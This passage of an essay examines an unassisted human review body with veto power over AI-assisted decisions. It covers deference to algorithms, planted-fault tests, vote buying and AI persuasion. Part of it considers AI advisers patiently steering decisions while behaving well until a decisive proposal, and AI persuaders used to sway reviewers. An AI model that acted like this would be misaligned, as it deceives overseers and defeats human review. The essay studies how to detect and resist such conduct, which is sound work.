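*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason to expect powers of review to weaken. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to run. If AI systems replace that labour and thought, voters and consumers also lose leverage. Decision-makers then face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist lose out to those who don't.

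The unassisted body would be especially exposed to this decline, because nothing else in the society would depend on its work. A country that waited a year for 100 people to deliberate might fall behind a rival that did not. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A public failure by a widely used AI adviser could interrupt the decline and remind people why they had kept the body, but that would help only if its members still knew how to do the job.

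### Whether an unused veto still works

An unused veto may still deter bad proposals. In the asteroid example, the assisted process offered 70 instead of 80 because the body was expected to reject 80, and there was no veto.

Counting vetoes cannot show whether this is happening. In the worked example, the body rejected about 29% of the proposals that reached it, so ten approvals in a row would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. A run like that suggests something has changed, but the cause could be that drafters have started to anticipate objections, that the proposals have improved, or that the members have stopped objecting.

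Britain has an example of influence that a list of refusals would not show. Parliament needs the monarch's consent, which is separate from royal assent, to pass bills that affect the Crown's powers or property. In 1973 the Queen's private lawyer pressed ministers to change a bill that might have exposed her shareholdings, but outsiders had no evidence of this until 2021, when *The Guardian* reported on documents from the National Archives that showed it. Buckingham Palace said that the monarch's role in giving consent was purely formal.

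A society could avoid such a wait by requiring the assisted process to publish its dated drafts and any forecasts of how the 100 would vote. If the drafters removed permanent ownership after predicting a rejection, the veto had an effect. Researchers could also compare proposals just above the size that triggers review with proposals just below it. If the larger ones had more safeguards, that would suggest the prospect of review led proposers to add them. But the comparison would be less reliable because proposers who wanted to avoid review would choose the smaller size.

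Deterrence may also end before the public notices. AI advisers that can predict members' votes would be the first to detect that members had begun to defer, and the AI-assisted process could then stop adjusting its proposals to avoid members' objections.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

The best evidence on what happens when people overrule an algorithm comes from bail hearings. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. Each recommendation to release or detain a defendant came from a simple points score based on facts such as age and previous arrests. Judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

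By law, judges were to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or commit a new offence. The study compared each judge's record with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants, so leniency alone did not count against a judge. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned judges almost at random, so the study could estimate this from the records of judges who released nearly everyone.

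Overruling the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and seem to have made good use of information it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health or finances. The weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and they became harsher after hearing a case in which someone else on release had committed a serious violent crime.

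These results are discouraging for a veto, but the setting was very different. Judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, while the 100 would have months. The result for the best judges also suggests that reviewers need to know something the adviser does not. The 100 would know how ordinary people expect to live with a division of space, but an AI adviser could learn much of that from surveys.

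### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

When people alone beat the AI system, the two together did better than either, but when the AI system was better, adding people made the result worse by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the system's answers 69%.

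Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. A follow-up on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same pattern in almost entirely new studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also tested AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers with only small human checks, so some errors are likely. People working with AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

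Average accuracy is a poor way to judge a safeguard, however, because a safeguard can make ordinary decisions slightly worse and still be worth keeping for rare, serious failures. Most of these experiments gave people an adviser with ordinary faults, so they provide little evidence of how well reviewers would catch an adviser steering a decision.

### The 80% figure

Experiments with a deliberately faulty adviser address that question more directly. The claim that people accept an AI system's wrong answers about 80% of the time became common in 2026, and the blog post *In the AI Era, Reviewing Is Not Independent Judgment* attributes the figure to a sample of 1,372 people. The figure comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), and it applies more narrowly than the claim suggests.

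Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. The 80% comes from the first experiment, in which 238 people had the assistant, and counts only the times they opened the chat and the assistant was wrong. Across all the experiments, people followed the wrong answer 73% of the time. When they received immediate feedback and a small payment for each correct answer, they still followed it 58% of the time.

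Some of those people may have reached the tempting answer on their own, so the change in accuracy better measures the assistant's influence. In the first experiment, people without the assistant got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71% right when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Having the assistant also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong.

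In the third experiment, among participants without payments or feedback, those who opened the chat at most once got 48% right when the assistant was accurate and 42% when it was faulty. Those who opened it more often got 77% and 27%. At those rates, avoiding the assistant improves accuracy only if it is wrong more than about two thirds of the time. Participants chose how much to use it, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Still, the results support keeping an unassisted check alongside an assisted process more than having everyone work without AI.

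### Green's objection

A weak check may be worse than none. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee algorithms in government. He concluded that most research found people unable to do what these policies asked. He also argued that such policies legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can justify adopting a bad algorithm by giving a human the final say, then blame that human when the algorithm fails. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" is too vague to assure anyone of real oversight.

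An unassisted body whose members approved everything would have the same effect on a larger scale. Citizens might accept a permanent division of the galaxies more readily because 100 people had reviewed it, even if those people had merely deferred.

But Green's criticism is about officials who check an algorithm's individual outputs, and he distinguishes them from bodies such as people's councils. His remedy requires an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. The 100 could do some of that work by deciding which questions the assisted process may use AI advisers for. They would face that decision less often than individual proposals, and would not have to outthink an adviser on each one.

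### A verdict before the proposal

The bail judges and the puzzle solvers could all see the advice before they had settled on a view. The 100 could instead spend several weeks, before they receive the proposed division of space, debating whether anyone should own a galaxy permanently and what later generations should be able to change. They would then vote once before reading the proposal and again afterwards, as suggested earlier for the panels' arguments in a tiebreak.

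The first vote should be a baseline and not a veto, because nobody can fairly reject a text they have not read. If 70 members oppose permanent ownership before reading the text and only 30 oppose it after, the members who switched may have learned something, or the text may have misled them. They could publish the argument that changed their minds, and a shift that large could trigger a public hearing before the approval takes effect.

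There is little direct evidence that this order helps groups. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues had 46 students solve logic puzzles with a simulated AI system, either alone or in teams of four. Some teams discussed each puzzle before seeing the system's answer, and others discussed it afterwards. The teams relied on the system less than individuals did, and talking to peers seemed to help more than the system did. The study had only six teams, too few to show much about which order is best.

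The body could test the effect on itself by giving 50 members only the text of a proposal and the other 50 the text with the assisted process's reasons. The two halves would vote separately, then exchange papers and deliberate together. A gap of less than about 20 percentage points between their votes could easily be due to chance, so the test would detect only a large effect.

### Planted faults

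Airport X-ray machines sometimes add an image of a gun or bomb to the scan of a real bag, then display a message that it was a test. This is partly because people tend to miss what they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Planted faults could keep the 100 alert in the same way and make rejection a normal event. They would also raise the share of rejections that are correct, which was only 21.5% in the worked example. If the body reviewed 40 planted bad proposals for every 100 real ones, and caught planted faults as often as real ones, that share would be about 59%.

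That improvement would not change how a perfectly rational member votes if she cared only about real outcomes. Her vote on a test has no effect, so she should vote as if every proposal were real, and she then has the same reason to defer as before. Planted faults work only if they keep members attentive or if members care about their test scores.

Members would also suspect a fake proposal that nobody else had heard of, because the public would know about any real plan to divide the galaxies. It might be easier to insert one bad clause into a real proposal before publication, let the members take a preliminary vote, and then reveal the clause. People outside the assisted process would have to write the clause.

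Good scores on planted errors could still mislead, partly because moral errors are hard to plant, but also for other reasons. In 2015 undercover inspectors reportedly got fake weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although the airports already tested screeners by projecting images of threats onto their X-ray displays.

### A public record and a renewal date

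A published record of which vetoes proved right would help members learn, but it would be incomplete in the same way as the bail data, because nobody sees what a rejected proposal would have done. The bail study dealt with this gap by using data on 62 judges and tens of thousands of cases, but a body that issues three vetoes in a decade has too few cases to do the same.

Some vetoes are easier to check than others. If the 100 doubted a forecast of how fast probes can travel, later tests could show whether the forecast was right, so members should state in advance what would prove them wrong. No test could settle an objection to permanent ownership, and if the assisted process kept the record of vetoes, it would probably judge that objection by its own values.

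Publicity could also make members more timid without making them more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, with little change in misconduct. The record should therefore cover wrong approvals as well as wrong vetoes, and describe the body's decisions without showing how each member voted.

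The vote every ten years on whether to keep the body, suggested earlier as a source of legitimacy, would also prevent the Canadian outcome, in which a power no one uses stays in the constitution. Before voting, people should see how many planted faults the body caught and how often drafters changed a proposal because of it. If it caught few faults and never changed a proposal, voters could repair or abolish it, and either would be more honest than keeping it for reassurance. The risk is that they would abolish it after a long calm period, when trust in the advisers was highest, whether or not the advisers deserved that trust.

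### When decline is the right outcome

Supporters of handoff could see the decline as a success. If the assisted process approves only 2% of bad proposals, the veto does more good than harm only when a wrong approval is more than about 18 times as bad as a wrong rejection, up from 3.7 times in the original example. If there were no risk of steering, members who deferred to such a process would usually be right.

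A good record is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it looks, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people start with three theories about the assisted process and then see 30 decisions turn out well:

| Theory | Probability before | Probability after 30 good decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 60% | 84% |
| Careless, with one decision in ten visibly failing | 30% | 2% |
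| Steered, but well behaved until a decisive proposal | 10% | 14% |

The record of 30 successes nearly rules out carelessness, but it makes patient steering slightly more likely than before, because a patiently steered process would produce the same successes as an honest one. Another 300 good decisions would hardly change the 14% probability of steering.

Only evidence that would differ between honest and steered advisers can lower the 14% chance that the advisers are steered. Researchers might inspect the advisers' internal workings for their motives, as Adelstein wants. If the inspection could detect steering 80% of the time with no false alarms, and it found nothing, the chance would fall to about 3%. Separately built advisers, commissioned by people with opposing interests, could also re-examine old decisions for faults that nobody noticed at the time. The people who run these checks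 should not depend on the advisers they are checking, which may be difficult if the inspection needs AI.

A 3% chance of steering might be low enough to let the veto lapse for decisions that a later society can reverse, but it seems too high for a permanent division of the galaxies. A society could reasonably narrow the veto to irreversible proposals as trust grows. The 100 would then have very little real work, so they would need the planted faults even more to stay in practice.

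## Bribery, persuasion and capture of the body

A body that can stop what everyone else has agreed is an obvious target. Someone who wants to prevent the division of space could try to turn a whole society and its advisers against the division, or win over a few of the 100. Someone who wants a bad division adopted also has a reason to target the 100, since they may be the last people able to refuse it.

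### The Polish liberum veto

The liberum veto is the extreme case. From the mid-seventeenth century to the late eighteenth, any deputy in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, could end the session and cancel everything it had passed by calling "I do not allow!" The rule existed because each deputy spoke for a region, and outvoting even one region seemed to violate the equality of the nobility.

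At first, other deputies usually persuaded or frightened an objector into giving way. In 1652 Władysław Siciński blocked an extension of the session, which set a dangerous precedent. In 1669 a deputy from Kyiv broke up a Sejm before it had finished its business, and the Sejm of 1688 collapsed before it had elected its presiding officer.

About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them passed no legislation. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those failures to the liberum veto. In the 30 years to 1763, only one session passed any laws. Russia and Prussia wanted a weak neighbour and were paying deputies to object, as were some of Poland-Lithuania's own magnates.

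Deputies could avoid the veto by declaring the Sejm a confederation, which decided by majority, and reforms in the 1760s introduced majority voting on most economic and tax matters. Foreign powers then defended the veto because they profited from it. The constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished it, but two years later a Sejm under Russian and Prussian pressure undid the constitution and ratified the second partition of the country. The third partition, in 1795, ended the Commonwealth.

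The veto has had defenders, including the political scientist Dalibor Roháč, who credits it with restraining the monarchy and helping to preserve religious tolerance while much of Europe was at war over religion. But it was a terrible rule for a country with rich and hostile neighbours, because a buyer needed only one deputy. If each of 100 deputies had an independent 1% chance of being for sale, there would be a 63% chance that at least one could be bought, but only about a 0.05% chance that at least six could.

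### How many members an attacker needs

Requiring many members to object therefore makes a veto much harder to buy. But it also makes a veto easier to prevent. The table shows how many of the 100 an attacker would have to turn, depending on how many objections a veto requires:

| Members who favour a veto before the attack | Attacker's aim | Threshold of 51 | Threshold of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Cause a veto | 6 | 15 |
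| 65 | Prevent a veto | 15 | 6 |

In the second row, the attacker has to bring support down to 50 if the threshold is 51, but only to 59 if it is 60.

The right threshold for a veto therefore depends on which attacker a society fears more. A high threshold makes it harder for a claimant who expects to win a race for the galaxies to get a proposal vetoed, but it also helps an AI adviser that is steering the assisted process towards a bad division. For an irreversible proposal, I would worry more about the AI adviser, unless the default is getting worse quickly.

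Attackers can also change the outcome by keeping members away. If a veto needs 51 objections in a body of 100 and 65 members favour one, an attacker can prevent it by keeping 15 of them at home. If a veto instead needed a majority of those voting, he would have to keep 30 away to force a 35–35 tie. But that rule would help an attacker who wants a veto. With 45 members in favour and 55 against, he could get one by keeping 11 opponents away, which would gain him nothing under the fixed threshold. Compulsory attendance seems better than either rule.

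### Buying votes for almost nothing

*Bribing Voters*, by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó (2004), shows that bribing a large group can cost almost nothing, although it is natural to assume that it costs more than bribing one person.

Suppose all 100 members believe a proposal would do each of them $1,000 of harm, and that 51 objections would stop it. An attacker promises each member $1 for approving it, plus $1,000 if her approval is decisive. If her vote doesn't change the outcome, approving earns her $1. If it does, the extra $1,000 makes up for the harm, so she is $1 better off either way. Everyone reasons the same way, so all 100 approve, nobody's vote is decisive, and the attacker pays $100 in total for a proposal that does $100,000 of harm.

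The trick works only if members care about nothing but the outcome. If each member would need $200 to vote against her conscience or risk prison, the attacker has to pay that much to at least 51 of them, or $10,200 in total. The trick also requires the attacker to see how each member voted. With a secret ballot, he can only promise payments that depend on the result, and he has to offer 50 members a little over $1,000 each to make the proposal worthwhile for them. Secrecy raises the cost of the bribe from $100 to about $50,000.

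The trick also fails if approval must be unanimous, because every vote is then decisive and the attacker has to compensate all 100 members. But unanimity also lets any member block a proposal, as the liberum veto did, so an attacker can buy a block very cheaply. Dal Bó considers a compromise in which some number of members can switch the group to unanimity by secret vote. If 20 of the 100 could do so, buying approval would cost about $81,000. However, 20 stubborn members could then give every member a veto.

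Few people would commit a serious crime for a dollar, and a briber may find it hard to convince anyone that he will keep such a complicated promise, so the $100 should not be taken literally. But a group's size is still a poor defence against bribery if each member thinks her own vote hardly matters. The attacker could also offer something other than cash, such as a research centre for a member's home town, which her neighbours might thank her for.

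### When two sides bid

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two competing vote buyers who make offers in turn, where the one who is losing always gets a last chance to lure members away. Buying a large majority can then be cheaper than buying a bare one.

Suppose the 100 members have no view of their own, one buyer wants a veto, and a rival who moves last will spend up to $60,000 to prevent it. If the first buyer pays 51 members to object, the rival needs to win back just one, so each of the 51 must receive $60,000, or about $3.1 million in all. If the first buyer pays all 100, the rival needs to win back 50, so $1,200 each, or $120,000 in all, is enough to deter the rival.

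A lopsided vote does not prove that members were free of influence. When two sides compete to buy votes, the side that moves last has a large advantage, because the first must spend at least twice its rival's budget to be sure of winning. A society can reduce that advantage by cutting off members' contact with both sides at the same moment, some time before the vote.

The economist Jeffrey Banks later found a counterexample to one proposition in the 1996 paper. *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (Groseclose and Snyder, 2000) corrected the proposition by adding an assumption. The arithmetic above does not depend on that proposition.

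### Whether a lottery resists capture

The political theorist Samuel Bagg makes the best case for choosing members by lot in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*. Powerful people can influence elections and appointments, but not a fair draw. They also have less influence over the people drawn. A regulator may favour an industry that could later hire her, but someone who serves briefly and returns to her old job has no such incentive. Ordinary people are also less likely to share the blind spots of a political class. Bribes and threats remain possible, but Bagg thinks they are easier to police than a quiet understanding about future jobs.

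He argues that lotteries historically served mainly to stop any faction from capturing public office. Athens and several Italian republics used them this way, and lotteries helped protect English juries from interference by the powerful.

Critics, including Landa and Pevnick (2020) in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, reply that amateurs depend on whoever briefs them. As Bagg reports Landa and Pevnick's argument, shorter terms would make members of a legislature chosen by lot rely even more on how staff frame the issues. Longer terms would let members learn more, but also give them time to form factions and trade favours. *Lottocracy or psephocracy?* argues that government by lot would probably be more vulnerable to elite capture than a system with at least some elected legislators.

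Bagg largely accepts this objection to legislatures. He instead proposes citizens' juries with compulsory service, which would sit for a few days or weeks and decide whether a particular official ruling favoured a private interest. The question is narrow, and openly partisan advocates on each side supply most of the information, so neutral-looking staff have little to manipulate.

The unassisted body falls between the two. It answers yes or no to one proposal, like a jury, but "Is this a good way to divide the galaxies?" is a very open-ended question. Bagg doubts that randomly chosen citizens could independently judge even ready-made laws without long training. Asking the 100 only whether the division unfairly favours somebody would fit his model better, though they could not then reject a fair but unwise division.

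An attacker who needs six votes may do better to target one person who writes briefing papers than six members. The false report in the Ozawa case misled a Japanese review commission without anyone having to approach its members. The 100 should therefore hear from opposing advocates and call some witnesses of their own, and no single office should write everything they read. They also need to control the wording of the question.

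Choosing members by lottery does not protect against influence that reaches everyone. Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, a review of philosopher Alexander Guerrero's case for government by lot, raises the concern that members would arrive with views that powerful people had already shaped through the media. Guerrero hopes that hearing from experts, advocates and people affected would correct those views. A slant in the AI assistants that a whole population uses would reach members in the same way as media influence.

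### Secrecy, late selection and sequestration

Members of the unassisted body would not face re-election, so a secret ballot would reduce their accountability only slightly. In Dal Bó's model, public votes are better only when well-informed constituents can punish members for voting badly. But members also have to believe that the ballot is secret. Ascencio and Chang (2024), in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, argue that an offer to buy a vote can itself weaken that belief. A person might reasonably wonder why anyone would pay for a vote he could not check. Paper ballots, private booths and a ban on phones in the voting room would help.

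Hiding members' names makes them harder to approach, but it does not stop a member from approaching the attacker. In 1987 a Brooklyn jury acquitted the Mafia boss John Gotti. The court had kept the jurors' names secret, but one of them, George Pape, had contacted Gotti's associates and sold his vote for $60,000. The verdict had to be unanimous, so one juror was enough to prevent a conviction.

At Gotti's next major trial, in 1992, the court also *sequestered* the jurors, housing them under guard and controlling their contact with the outside world. They convicted him. Sequestration may have helped, but the prosecution also had secret recordings and the testimony of his second-in-command.

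Long sequestration is hard on people. The jurors in O. J. Simpson's murder trial spent almost nine months of 1995 in a hotel. The judge dismissed ten of them, and the rest reached a verdict in under four hours. Months of isolation would also drive away parents, carers and people with small businesses, which would defeat much of the purpose of a lottery. The Catholic Church isolates its cardinals only for the election. In May 2025, 133 of them met openly for days beforehand, then went into a conclave without phones and chose a pope by the second day. A week or two of isolation before the final vote seems a reasonable compromise for the 100.

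Another old defence is to choose the decision-makers late. In the fourth century BC, Athenian courts assigned jurors to cases by lot on the morning of the trial, so litigants did not know in advance whom to bribe. The 100 could not learn about the division of space in a morning, but 300 people could study it for months, and a lottery on the last day could pick the 100 who vote.

If 45% of the 300 favoured a veto, an attacker who wanted a 95% chance of getting one would have to turn about 37 people instead of six. But the result would depend more on luck, since even without an attack the final draw would produce a veto about 9% of the time. The other 200 would also have given months of their time without getting a vote, and some would understandably resent that.

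If someone discovers tampering with the 100, a newly drawn body should decide instead. If the decision went back to the assisted process, anyone who wanted the proposal adopted would have a reason to tamper and get caught. In 2009 the English Court of Appeal ordered a trial by judge alone for four men accused of a robbery at Heathrow, because an earlier trial had collapsed over jury tampering. Removing the jury may be sensible when the defendants want one.

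### What AI persuaders can do

Persuasion is legal, and it may work better than money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, on attempts to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. They were not told which they had been talking to.

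The AI systems beat every group of people: ordinary survey workers by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI system raised donations by 21 pence and canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

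Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. If the 55 members who do not favour a veto were as easy to persuade, one 14-minute conversation each with an AI system would persuade about 26 of them, and the attacker needs six. Members who had studied a proposal for months and heard both sides would surely be harder to persuade than paid survey participants. But even at the lowest rate for human persuaders, 13 members would change their minds, so human persuasion is also a threat.

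The rule against AI blocks these conversations while the 100 are serving, but it does not keep out people whom AI has coached. The evidence on coaching is mildly reassuring. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI system would have said in their place. The debaters then made about 50% more factual claims but became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). However, they had to compose every reply themselves, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, whereas a witness before the 100 could memorise testimony that an AI system had written.

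Written material is the larger gap. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters averaged 54. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI systems did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

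This suggests strict page limits on briefs and time limits for witnesses, with each side checking the other's claims before members read them. The experiment tested live chat, so nobody knows how well a page limit would work on a document an AI system had spent weeks perfecting. A limit also keeps out true and useful facts. Labelling a text as AI-written would probably do little, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

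In a September 2026 follow-up, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An attacker would therefore want to reach members just before they vote, which is another argument for isolating them at the end. But the study did not measure attitudes in between, so it doesn't show whether the effect would fade enough in two weeks. It also doesn't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which matters for members who have talked to AI systems for years before their names are drawn.

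An attacker could also influence members through their friends and relatives. The experiments paired strangers, and people often listen more to someone they trust. An attacker who cannot reach a member might persuade her brother, who would then repeat the argument to her, sincerely believing it was his own.

### How exposed each power is

The stronger the body's power, the more an attacker should be willing to pay for it, but the four powers do not line up quite as one might expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping a division for good is worth 100 to some claimant, and that each year of delay is worth 5. Taking the other figures from earlier examples, a bought rejection would be worth:

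| Power | Assumption | Value of a bought rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Binding veto | The rejection is final | 100 |
| Suspensive veto | Two years' delay, then the proposal passes | 10 |
| Advisory opinion | The authority accepts 40% of objections to good proposals | 40 |
| Tiebreak | Two independent panels split 18% of the time | 18 |

An advisory opinion can be a better target than a suspensive veto, because an authority that takes advice seriously may abandon the proposal. The tiebreak's value is 18 before anyone knows whether the panels will split. It rises to 100 once they have split, and an attacker who can cause a split does not have to wait for one.

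The ranking changes for an attacker who wants a bad proposal adopted. Silencing a body with a binding veto can decide whether the proposal passes, while silencing one that can only delay or advise gains much less, because an AI-assisted process that has been steered can override it anyway. The tiebreak is the only one of the four powers that lets a captured body adopt a proposal over an honest panel's objection.

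The defences should vary accordingly. Two weeks of guarded isolation for 100 people is a small burden compared with a permanent mistake about the galaxies, but it would be hard to justify for an opinion the authority is free to ignore.
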